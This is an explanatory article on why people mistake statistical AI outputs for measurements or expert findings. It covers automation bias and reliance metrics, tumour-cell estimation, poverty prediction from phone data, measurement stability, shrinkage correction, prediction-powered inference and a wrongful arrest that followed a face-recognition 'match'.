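# How users come to treat statistical AI outputs as expert observation or measurement

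## Prediction, measurement, trust and reliance defined

AI systems that classify images, forecast outcomes or answer questions produce statistical estimates, which are values inferred from patterns in data. People who use these systems often treat the estimates as something more certain, such as an instrument reading or an expert's finding. Researchers in human factors, psychology and computer science study this habit, mostly under the names automation bias and over-reliance. The research began largely with aircraft cockpits and now also covers medical software and chatbots.

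A pathologist opens a digital image of stained tissue and sees beside it the line "tumour cells 35%". The figure matters because a laboratory that sequences tumour DNA needs enough tumour in the sample, at least 25% for one common method. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) showed AI estimates of this kind to 28 pathology professionals. According to the paper, counting the cells by hand is more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists normally look briefly and estimate. A precise-looking percentage on a screen can look like the result of a count, so the pathologist has to ask whether anything was in fact counted.

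### How the software arrives at 35%

The software in that study is a supervised model, which means that its developers trained it on examples with the answers attached. Each example pairs an input x, here a patch of tissue image, with a label y, here the marks that annotators had placed on the cells to show which were tumour. The model is a function f with a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. Training compares f(x) with y on each example, scores the gap with a "loss" L, and adjusts θ to make the average loss smaller:

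minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The developers then fix θ and run the model on new images. The model outputs an estimate of the label, given the input. If the loss is the squared error, the best possible f returns the average label among inputs that look alike. With the loss most common in classification, it returns the share of such inputs that carry each label. Either way, the output describes a population of similar cases, and the user applies it to one of them. People usually call such an output a prediction, even when it concerns something already present, such as tumour cells on a slide.

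The software did count, in a sense. The model draws a box around each cell it detects and labels the cell tumour or non-tumour, and a program divides the number of tumour cells by the total. The division is exact, but each box and label is an estimate. Suppose a patch holds 1,000 cells, of which 200 are tumour. The model labels 180 of those as tumour, along with 170 of the other 800. The screen shows 35% when the true share is 20%, so the sample appears to meet the sequencing threshold but does not. A laboratory that sequences it may miss a mutation because the sample holds too little tumour DNA.

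Errors on this scale are realistic. Rosbach and colleagues trained their model on one collection of breast cancer images and tested people on images from that collection and two others. The model's detections were highly accurate on about half the images but had substantial errors in both directions on the rest. Someone shown only a percentage couldn't tell from it which kind of image they had.

### What would make it a measurement

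A measurement is a procedure that assigns a value to a property of a particular thing, with a known link to that property and a stated uncertainty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), whose vocabulary is the common reference for measurement professionals, defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude "can be expressed as a number and a reference", and it includes counts of entities. One can therefore measure the share of tumour cells. Whether a trained model measures it is a separate question that depends on three further ideas.

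A model's reference measurement is the recorded value it learns to reproduce. Here that is the set of cell marks, which at least one expert pathologist reportedly checked. Developers compute the model's error against this record, so a mistake in the record that the model reproduces does not count as an error.

Construct validity is the degree to which a number measures the property it is supposed to measure. Tumour cell percentage, for example, is the share of cells that are tumour cells, and the epithelial cells from which many tumours grow are much larger than the inflammatory cells around them. A model that tracked the share of area that tumour cells occupy could therefore give very consistent figures for the wrong property.

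Measurement stability is how closely all the models that one training procedure could have produced agree about the same observation. Rosbach and colleagues trained their detector five times from different random starting points and kept the model with the best test score. The pathologist sees only that model's percentage and cannot tell what the other four would have shown for the same slide.

### Four sources of belief

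The pathologist could come to believe "35%" in four ways, and each one licenses different assumptions about error.

Someone who counts the cells has looked at what the number describes. Their mistakes are likely to be ones of attention or judgement, and they usually know which cells were doubtful and can recheck them.

Reading an instrument is different because the reader need not see what is being measured. An analyser that counts red blood cells relies on a physical process that links the count to the blood in the tube. Technicians check the machine against samples of known concentration. If the machine is in its working range, the reader may assume that the error on *each* sample stays within stated bounds.

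A colleague who looks at the slide and says "about a third" offers no such bounds. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, professionals working alone and without a time limit missed the reference value by an average of 13.6 percentage points. With the AI's help, they still missed it by 11.7 points. But the listener may assume that the colleague can give reasons when asked, and would speak up if the stain were bad or the tissue unusual.

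From a statistical model's test results, a user can infer about how often its estimates will be wrong by a given amount over many cases like those in the test set. That frequency applies to a new slide only if the slide resembles the test cases. Unless someone has built a check for this, the model returns a number even when the image is unsuitable.

These categories overlap in practice, since analysers contain statistical software and experts reason from frequencies. Philosophers also dispute whether an AI's output is more like an instrument reading or like testimony. But a person who mistakes an estimate for a reading assumes that the error in this case is bounded, when only the average error over other cases has been established. Someone who mistakes it for an expert's finding assumes, also without grounds, that the case would have been flagged if it were unusual.

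### Three meanings of calibration

Much confusion comes from the word "calibration", which has a separate meaning for instruments, for probabilities and for users.

Instrument calibration means adjusting an instrument's readings against a standard, as with the blood analyser. Probability calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% should turn out true. It applies only to outputs that are probabilities, such as "35% chance of malignancy". "Tumour cells 35%" looks similar on a screen, but it estimates a proportion of cells. A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that outputs 10% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

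The third meaning of calibration applies to the user's trust, which researchers call calibrated, or "appropriate", when it matches how well the system performs. A developer can improve a model's probability calibration without correcting the user's misplaced trust.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and argue for distinguishing trust from reliance, because either can occur without the other. A person may trust a system highly without ever having assessed its advice, or distrust it and still have to use it.

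Research supports distinguishing trust from reliance. In an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the system and their tendency to follow its advice, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with it. Participants with less trust made more use of the underlying evidence. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a sharper difference between trust and reliance. In interviews, students described AI as prone to fabrication and weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it more than on the human experts they trusted, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that a low score on a trust questionnaire is poor evidence that someone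 is being careful.

Trust can also rest on the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people, or on mental-state attribution, the belief that the system has capacities such as reasoning, intention or feeling. A person can hold either belief without the other.

Over-reliance is the behavior of accepting an output that is wrong, or accepting one without the checking that the stakes and the system's error rate call for. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole, despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

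### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own sound judgement. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output. For example, the pathologist has privately settled on 20%, sees the software's 35%, and writes 35%. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software leaves a cluster of tumour cells unmarked, and a pathologist who would have noticed it unaided never looks there. Omission errors are harder to study in records of everyday use because those records contain no wrong advice that someone accepted.

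The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Older research in aviation and monitoring found both kinds of error with automation that did not use AI.

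In one experiment, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they held favourable attitudes towards AI, or if correction took extra effort. The second result suggests that people's beliefs about machines may not fully explain over-reliance. Some participants may have let an error stand because fixing it was more work, even though they had no inflated view of the system.

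### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments follow a two-step design, as 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review did. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's output, and then gives a final answer. Three measures are common:

- Agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions
- Switching rate = decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions on which the person first disagreed with it
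- Weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

The last of these, the weight of advice, is for numerical estimates. If the pathologist's initial estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 55, the weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75, meaning that the pathologist moved three quarters of the way to the advice. Zero means no movement, 1 means full adoption, and a negative value means that the person moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. If the initial estimate is 58 and the advice is 60, moving one point towards the advice gives a weight of 0.5.

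A weight of advice of 0.75 seems high compared with the earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. That research found that people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and that moving halfway would generally be reasonable when the advice is independent of their own estimate. But the same weight of 0.75 can make an estimate more or less accurate. If the true value is 58, the pathologist's error falls from 18 points to 3, and if it is 42, the error grows from 2 points to 13.

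Agreement is an even weaker measure of reliance. Suppose a reader and a model each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% before the reader sees any advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an agreement rate cannot separate reliance from cases where the person reached the same answer independently. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the AI first disagreed.

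Knowing how often people follow an AI also doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right in two of three cases and a person who follows it in two of the three. If the person follows the two correct outputs and overrides the wrong one, all three decisions are right. If the person instead follows the wrong output and one correct one, and overrides the other, only one decision is right, although the following rate is still 66.7%.

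What separates these two people is how they handle disagreement, and on a yes-or-no question there are only four ways it can go:

| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the person |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance (a commission error) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person correctly held firm |

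*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates how often people accepted the AI's recommendation after first disagreeing with it, separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. Where no first answer was recorded, it estimates acceptance by comparison with a group that worked without AI.

The rate of automation bias can depend heavily on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of 7%, because in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates a professional who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold crossed to the wrong side after wrong advice. The 560 include every case where the AI was right and this error could not occur. Professionals crossed the threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times, and 38 of those crossings, or 57%, were from the correct side to the wrong one. Some crossings may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the AI's influence, because professionals made the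 two estimates two weeks apart and no comparison group repeated the task unaided.

There is also a disagreement about what should count as over-reliance in the first place. Many studies count every acceptance of a wrong output. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this judges people by information they did not have. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the AI given that it differs from the person's own answer:

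γ = Pr(final = AI | AI ≠ own answer)

Over-reliance then means that γ exceeds the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of disagreements and nothing about a case reveals whether it is one of them. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, even though one disagreement in five will end in a wrong answer. Those wrong answers are over-reliance under the outcome-based definition but not under Guo and colleagues' definition. Their objection to the outcome-based definition seems right where checking is impossible. But where the pathologist could have zoomed in and counted a corner of the slide, "the same information" is too generous a standard, because part of the complaint is that the person did not get more information.

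All of these measures require a distinct decision, and most also require a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with language models often have neither. A user may accept one sentence of a reply and reject the next, or adopt the model's framing of a problem several turns before deciding anything. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user opens the sources.

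## When a model's output is a measurement

Experiments on reliance need a right answer to score people against. In everyday use there often isn't one, which is usually why someone turned to a model. For example, governments and aid agencies need to know where poor people live, but in many low-income countries the household surveys that measure poverty are years old or too coarse.

Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, used phone records to try to fill this gap in Rwanda. They surveyed by phone 856 customers of the country's largest mobile network and, with their consent, linked the answers to each person's log of calls and texts. Software turned the logs into several thousand figures per person, such as how much they called, when, and from where. A regression method then kept the figures that helped predict the person's wealth.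 The researchers ran the resulting model on 1.5 million customers they had not surveyed.

"Wealth" here meant an index built from eight questions. Five asked whether the household owned a refrigerator, radio, television, bicycle or motor scooter, and the others covered electricity, household size and the number of children. The index was the first principal component of the answers, the weighted sum that captures the most variation among respondents. The weights therefore depend on which answers tend to go together in the sample, not on a theory of poverty.

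For individuals, the predictions correlated with the index at r = 0.68, which means they accounted for about 46% of its variation (R² ≈ 0.46). Mean predicted wealth correlated more strongly with the results of a government survey of 12,792 households, at 0.92 across Rwanda's 30 districts and 0.79 across 492 village-sized clusters. The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, whereas a national household survey typically costs over $1 million and takes at least a year. The researchers also mapped areas with as few as 5 to 15 subscribers, but acknowledged that the accuracy of those estimates "cannot be directly verified".

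### Predictive reframing

The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug uses this study to illustrate what Mussgnug calls predictive reframing. Researchers begin by asking how poor the people in a place are, which is a measurement problem. They replace it with a prediction problem, asking what value this index would take if someone did the survey there. They test the model's predictions against known index values, then present its output as an answer to the measurement problem. In a University of Washington news item, the eScience Institute's *Predicting Poverty And Wealth From Mobile Phone Metadata*, Blumenstock says that phone data "can be used to estimate wealth and poverty". The eight questions appear only in the study's supplement.

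People who treat a model's poverty estimates as measurements overlook the choice of index. An asset index records what households own, but after a failed harvest, an aid agency wants to know who is short of food this month, and a household with a radio and a bicycle can still go hungry. Some researchers do distinguish between assets and consumption. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), which covers 13,985 small administrative areas in Sri Lanka, separates agreement with an asset index from poverty measured by household consumption.

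One could reply that this is just a division of labour, in which developers check the model against the index and economists check the index against poverty. Mussgnug's answer is that a good prediction of a good index can still be a bad guide to poverty, because the model's errors may themselves be related to poverty. Correlations show how much room there is for this. If a prediction correlates with an index at *a*, and the index correlates with poverty at *b*, then the correlation between the prediction and poverty can lie anywhere in the range

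ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a = 0.68, as in Rwanda, and b = 0.70, the range runs from about −0.05 to almost 1. The extremes are unlikely, but two separate validation studies can't rule them out. Near the top of the range, the model tracks poverty better than the index does, so some of what the developer counts as error is an improvement.

Mussgnug proposes treating models trained against a poverty index as automatically calibrated measurements. When a watchmaker sets a watch against a reference clock, the watch measures time, and nobody says that it predicts the clock's reading. Similarly, training would calibrate the model against the index, and using the model afterwards would be an attempt to measure poverty. Developers would then have to defend the output as a measure of poverty, and a high correlation with the index would no longer be enough.

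In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that a test score measures how well a model performs on a particular dataset, and that any larger claim needs further assumptions. Their procedure for defending such a claim, adapted from psychological testing, is to state the claim, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

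The claim that one Rwandan district is poorer than another assumes, among other things, that phone owners are representative of their districts and that the eight answers indicate the same standard of living in Kigali as in a farming village. Blumenstock and colleagues have evidence on the first assumption. Their district correlation was 0.917 against phone-owning households and 0.916 against all households. On the second, Mussgnug reports in *AI Operationalism* finding no discussion in the article or its supplement of whether the index suits Rwanda.

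That later paper also makes the original proposal look harder to carry out. Mussgnug argues that equating poverty with an index can be strategic rather than naive, because the word "poverty" makes a result look relevant to policy and spares researchers from justifying a target they chose for convenience. If so, calling the models measurements could make things worse, since developers would gain a more authoritative word without doing the extra work. The stakes have also risen since 2015, because a few aid programmes have used such predictions to choose recipients.

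### Can a model be a measuring instrument?

Boge (2025), in *Models*, rejects the comparison with instruments altogether. The argument is about scientific models and computer simulations in general, so it needs some adapting before it applies to trained models. Boge mainly reconstructs and replies to three arguments from the philosophical literature, including one from Boge's own earlier work.

Some philosophers argue that models must be measuring instruments because scientists cannot measure without them. For example, a pendulum gives an accurate value for gravity only with a model that corrects for friction and other complications. Boge replies that being indispensable doesn't make something an instrument. A coffee maker is also indispensable if a technician can't operate the apparatus before having a coffee, but that doesn't make it a measuring instrument.

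Another argument starts from the fact that computers take part in measurement. A thermometer slightly changes the temperature of a small cup of tea, and a simulation can correct for this, so the number on the computer's display looks like a reading. Boge answers that in a real instrument, the thing being measured has to cause the change in the reading. A clairvoyant physicist who knew every state of a system in advance could turn a dial to match. The dial would correlate perfectly with the system but would be a poor measuring device, because the system does not move it.

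The argument that comes closest to Mussgnug's is based on calibration. Physicists tune a model's parameters to data to reduce error, just as technicians adjust an instrument. Boge accepts this but denies that the model and the instrument therefore do the same job. Improving a particle detector's resolution requires building smaller cells, while improving a model requires thinking differently about the particles. Boge calls models "cognitive instruments", meaning that people use them to draw inferences from the numbers that measuring instruments supply.

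On this view, the phone network's log would be the reading and the wealth model would be part of the reasoning about it. Boge's demand for a causal link is easier to meet here than in a simulation, since a customer who makes fewer calls changes the model's output. But poverty is only one influence on calling. If the network cut its prices, predicted wealth could shift across a district even if no household's wealth had changed.

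The philosophy preprint *Are the AI models used in science really models?* argues that the neural networks used in most sciences are measuring instruments rather than models. Its main example is a trial in India that paid farmers not to burn the residue left after harvest. Inspectors couldn't time their visits well because the evidence of a fire disappears within days, so the researchers trained a model to find burn scars in satellite images and took each scar as a sign of burning. The preprint acknowledges that this model was of a simpler kind than a neural network. Burning fell among farmers who received part of the money in advance, but not among those who waited for all of it.

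The burn-scar model is much more plausibly measuring something than the phone model is. Fire causes burn scars, and little else on a harvested field does. This difference seems more important than whether to call either model an instrument, because a user who knows how the property affects the input can work out what else might affect it.

### Measurement stability

A mercury thermometer and an electronic one work in different ways, but people can swap one for the other because they agree. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, asks whether trained models are interchangeable in this sense. With another random starting point, another sample of data or another choice of sensors, a developer would have ended up with a different model, perhaps with the same test error. Žliobaitė calls the measurement of a quantity z stable if

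for all m₁, m₂ in M_z, all o in O and all c in C_z: m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

M_z is the set of models that the procedure could have produced to measure z. O is the set of possible observations, such as the state of the air at one moment. φ₁(o) is the observation o in the form that model m₁ takes as input, such as readings from four particular sensors. C_z is the set of contexts, such as seasons or sites, that make no difference to what z means. The sign ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. The formula means that any two models in M_z must give the same value for the same observation.

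Low error doesn't guarantee that a model's output is a measurement. Suppose one model reads 2 degrees too high on every warm day and 2 degrees too low on every cold day, while another does the reverse. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but they disagree by 4 degrees every day, and their estimates of how much warmer July was than January differ by 8 degrees.

Probability calibration doesn't show that models agree either. For numerical estimates, it means that a model's 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Two models can both achieve this while erring in opposite directions on the same days. Robustness tests disturb the inputs of a single model and check how much its performance suffers, so they don't compare models. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are accurate, since models that learned from the same faulty records may agree closely and all be wrong.

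Žliobaitė's case study uses a public dataset of air-quality readings to fit two linear models that estimate temperature from four inputs each. Both models use absolute and relative humidity. Model A also uses the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and Model B uses those for non-methane hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of the record and tested them on the last 20%, skipping the 20% in between so that conditions had time to drift.

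The models had similar mean squared errors in both periods. Their stated ranges were about equally reliable at nine confidence levels from 10% to 90%, and their errors grew similarly as Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. By the usual standards, a user could have picked either one. But the difference between their outputs changed systematically with the true temperature, so they failed the stability condition. Žliobaitė concludes that neither model's output counts as a measurement of temperature, and that the failure is no reason to prefer either model.

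The example shows that standard tests can miss this kind of disagreement, but not how common or serious the problem is. The definition doesn't specify how many degrees of disagreement are too many. One could also object that models with different sensors come from two procedures rather than one. Some of the disagreement may also come from using linear models, since the known formula for calculating temperature from absolute and relative humidity is nonlinear.

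The practical advice to train several models and compare their outputs is still sound. The developers of the tumour-cell software, for example, could have shown pathologists how much the outputs of all five detectors varied.

In Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, the broader point is that uncertainty enters at a different stage when an instrument learns. With a conventional instrument, uncertainty limits what scientists can conclude from a reading. With a trained model, the choice of data and model type also helps to determine what the reading is a reading *of*. (The paper leaves aside the question, which it credits to Duede, of whether AI falls somewhere between instrument and agent.)

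### Shrinkage

Even models that agree perfectly can share an error that comes from training itself. A model that minimises squared error aims to return the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, f(X) = E[Y | X]. Villages that look the same in a satellite image differ in wealth, and the average hides those differences. The variance of true wealth splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(f(X)) + the average variance of Y among cases with the same inputs

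For such a model, R² is the first part as a share of the total, so

Var(f(X)) = R² × Var(Y)

If R² is 0.5, the predictions have half the variance of the true values, or 71% of their standard deviation. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the relationship between predictions and true values is linear, its slope is also R²:

average prediction = mean + R² × (true value − mean)

A village 20 points above the mean is then predicted, on average, to be 10 above, and a village 20 points below the mean to be 10 below. Shrinkage is easy to miss because the predictions look right when villages are grouped by predicted value. Villages predicted to be 10 points above the mean are, on average, 10 points above it.

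However, the map tends to understate differences between villages. The true gap between those two villages is 40 points, but the expected gap on the map is 20. The map also makes extreme poverty look rarer than it is. If wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, about 16% of villages are more than 20 points below the mean, but only about 8% of the predictions are. A correlation can't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on scale. The 0.92 for Rwanda's districts would be the same if every predicted difference between districts were half as large.

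In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) found that models estimating African villages' wealth from satellite images shrink their predictions toward the mean. The models had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76, but their average slope was 0.79, so they overestimated the wealth of poor places and underestimated that of rich ones. Averaging over districts didn't remove the problem, as the slope for district means was still only 0.83.

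The same paper shows what happens when researchers use a map like this to evaluate a policy. Suppose each prediction follows

prediction = k × true value + m + noise

and a programme raises true wealth by τ on average. To estimate the effect, the researchers subtract the mean prediction for places without the programme from the mean for places with it. The constant m cancels and the noise averages out, leaving k × τ. With k = 0.79, a programme that raised wealth by 6 points would seem to have raised it by 4.7, and with k = 0.5 by only 3. A government might then cancel a programme that was worth its cost.

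This result assumes that the programme doesn't affect the map's errors. A programme that gave out metal roofs might make villages look richer from above than they had become, and the map would exaggerate the effect. Cash that families spent on school fees might leave no visible trace.

A simple remedy is to estimate k and m on villages with known wealth, then subtract m from each prediction and divide by k to reverse the shrinkage. In Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud's simulations, the slope between estimated and true effects rose from 0.535 without correction to 1.008 with it. They also tested corrections on real aid projects, where they could compare the results with estimates from survey data. The gain there was smaller, with their best method reducing the average error from 0.69 to 0.57 points.

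Reversing the shrinkage makes the map better for comparing groups but worse for estimating single villages. With R² = 0.5, it turns a prediction of 10 above the mean into 20 above, even though villages with that prediction are on average only 10 above. The mean squared error doubles, to what it would be if the developer assigned every village the national average.

### Prediction-powered inference

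If researchers can measure even a small sample directly, they can correct an average without knowing why the model is wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this that makes no assumptions about how the model works. For an average, it is

corrected estimate = mean prediction + mean of (measured value − predicted value) in the sample

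Suppose a ministry wants to know what share of households have electricity. A model's predictions average 0.62 across 100,000 households. Surveyors visit 500 of them, chosen at random, and find electricity in 55%. The model's predictions for those 500 average 0.60. The mean error is therefore 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, and the corrected estimate is 0.62 + (−0.05) = 0.57.

Without the model, the ministry would have reported 0.55. The 500 households have slightly lower predictions than the full 100,000, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many homes without electricity, and the method adjusts for that. It also gives a more precise estimate. If the model's R² is 0.5, its errors have half the variance of the outcomes, so the 95% confidence interval narrows from about ±4.4 percentage points to ±3.1. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the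 rule of thumb that the reduction in the number of measured cases needed is roughly proportional to R². Here, 500 visits would give about the same precision as 1,000 visits without the model.

A poor model can make the basic estimate noisier than the survey alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, and chooses its value from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the weighted estimate as

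λ × mean prediction + mean of (measured value − λ × predicted value) in the sample

With λ = 0 the ministry gets the survey result, 0.55, and with λ = 1 it gets 0.57. With λ = 0.5 it gets 0.31 + (0.55 − 0.30) = 0.56. Any fixed weight λ gives an unbiased estimate, so the choice affects only precision.

The sample must be representative. If surveyors visit only villages near paved roads, they learn the model's average error near paved roads. The sample must also be kept out of the model's training data, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, because a model usually does better on cases it was trained on, and the correction would be too small. For researchers who have no ready-made model, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version that uses one small set of measured cases both to train a model and to correct it, rotating the cases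 so that none is used to correct a model trained on it.

Cost is another obstacle. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud developed their own corrections partly because new household surveys in Africa cost millions of dollars and the United States has cut the funding for them.

Prediction-powered inference also treats the reference measurement as the truth. If the surveyors record the eight Rwandan answers, the method gives an unbiased estimate of the average eight-answer index, but any error in the index as a measure of poverty remains. The method corrects only the average and leaves the prediction for each village unchanged.

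Officials deciding about a particular village need to know how far off its estimate could be. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, calculated this for satellite estimates of wealth across Africa, on an index from 0 to 100. They had the model produce a range for each neighbourhood, checked the ranges against places with survey data, and adjusted them so that 90% would contain the surveyed value. Their model's R² of 0.75 is among the best in the field, but the median range was 28.7 points wide. Around the average, a range that wide runs from 18.1 to 46.8, or from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

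The 90% holds across neighbourhoods as a whole, not for each one, so even these ranges don't bound the error in a single case as an instrument's specification would. To allocate aid, the researchers suggest using the model's estimate only where the whole range falls on one side of the eligibility line and sending surveyors everywhere else.

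## How a probability becomes a recorded fact

A stated range around a poverty estimate helps an aid official only if the official sees it, and often it gets lost on the way. An analyst turns the estimate into a word such as "poor", a colleague copies the word into a file, and someone else acts on the file without seeing a number. The arrest of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is one of the few cases with enough paperwork to trace an output through everyone who handled it.

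In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police arrested Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, the following August after face recognition software linked him to surveillance footage of the man. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026), and Dillon is suing with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Most of the details below come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so they are one side's allegations.

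### From score to warrant

Face recognition software converts each face into a template, a list of numbers, and scores how close two templates are. Developers choose the scale, which may run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 1,000 or up to 100%. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person. Working out that chance would require knowing, among other things, how often pairs with that score had turned out to show the same person in images of similar quality. The image in this case was allegedly a phone photograph of a computer screen playing the footage, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow, so an error rate from tests on well-lit portraits would be a poor guide.

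The software compares the new image with every photograph in a database and returns those that score above a threshold, or the highest-scoring few. If the user then passes on only the top name, the recipient can't see how close the other candidates scored. A top score of 93 with nobody else above 60 is a different finding from a top score of 93 with forty others above 90, but the recipient sees one name in both cases. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office sergeant who handled the search allegedly passed on neither the number of candidates nor their scores.

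The sergeant passed on the result as a "match". According to the investigating officer's notes, the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The word "match" makes a score, which is a matter of degree, sound like a decision that someone has already made. The officer saw the result only as a sentence in an email. The officer's department had a written policy that such results are "strictly investigative leads", but the email allegedly contained no such warning.

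The officer recorded the sentence in the case notes and repeated it the following July in the warrant application. A judge signed the warrant the next day. The judge could see the 93% match but could not tell from the application how poor the image was, how many other people had scored nearly as high, or how often the software was wrong.

The application also left out evidence against the match. The restaurant manager had called the suspect a regular customer. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over the three days around the incident. Dillon had told the officer by phone that he had never been to the town and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

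The ACLU argues that the phrase "93% match" led to every later step. That is hard to establish from one case, because detectives also settled on the wrong suspect before they had such software. According to Dillon, the officer said he had looked at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced. So the officer may also have relied on his own eyes, though only to judge a face the software had already picked out.

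The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face database that Florida police forces share, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It puts all the blame on the officer. But a judge who sees only the warrant application does not see the warning in the training manual.

### Why a search produces false matches

Suppose the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, and police search a database of 1,000,000 photographs. The expected number of false matches is

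1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

The search yields about ten wrong matches whether or not the person sought is in the database. If he is there and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven matches.

The chance that a particular match is right follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, adapt it to AI outputs. For a face search it becomes

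P(right, given a match) = (recall × prior) ÷ (recall × prior + false-match rate × (1 − prior))

Suppose the software's recall, the share of true matches it finds, is 99%. The prior is the probability, before the search, that a given photograph shows the person sought. If there is an even chance that he is in the database of 1,000,000 photographs, the prior for each photograph is 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000. A match then has only about a 4.7% chance of being correct.

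At a passport gate, the same software compares a traveller with a single photograph. Even if half of all travellers were impostors (a prior of 0.5), a match would be right about 99.999% of the time. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) explains that researchers distinguish the error rates of these two tasks. Everyday language, however, uses "match" for both. Someone who knows face recognition mainly from unlocking a phone has good reason to think that a match identifies a person.

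People can also easily misread an error rate. If a system wrongly matches strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, every match it reports can seem 99.999% certain to be correct. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that over-reliance is often a mistake of this kind, known as base-rate neglect, in which people judge how good the evidence is but ignore how unlikely the conclusion was beforehand. They support this proposal with earlier psychology research rather than an experiment of their own.

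Real searches differ from this calculation in several ways. Software that always returns its top few candidates will produce names whatever the false-match rate, and poor images make those names less reliable. Databases are also often larger. The Florida database held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 385 false matches. Other evidence also changes the prior. Dillon lived hundreds of miles from the restaurant, where the suspect was a regular, so his prior would have been well below the database average. A candidate who lived nearby would have had a prior well above it.

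### The witness who confirms the match

The warrant application also cited the restaurant manager's identification of Dillon, which looked like a second piece of evidence. In January 2024 an officer had shown her six photographs, and she picked Dillon's, writing that she was 100% sure. The application noted that the software had identified the same man.

The two identifications were not independent. The software had selected Dillon because his face resembled the one in the footage, and the ACLU argues that the other five photographs were chosen for their resemblance to Dillon. An innocent man put in a lineup this way is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in it.

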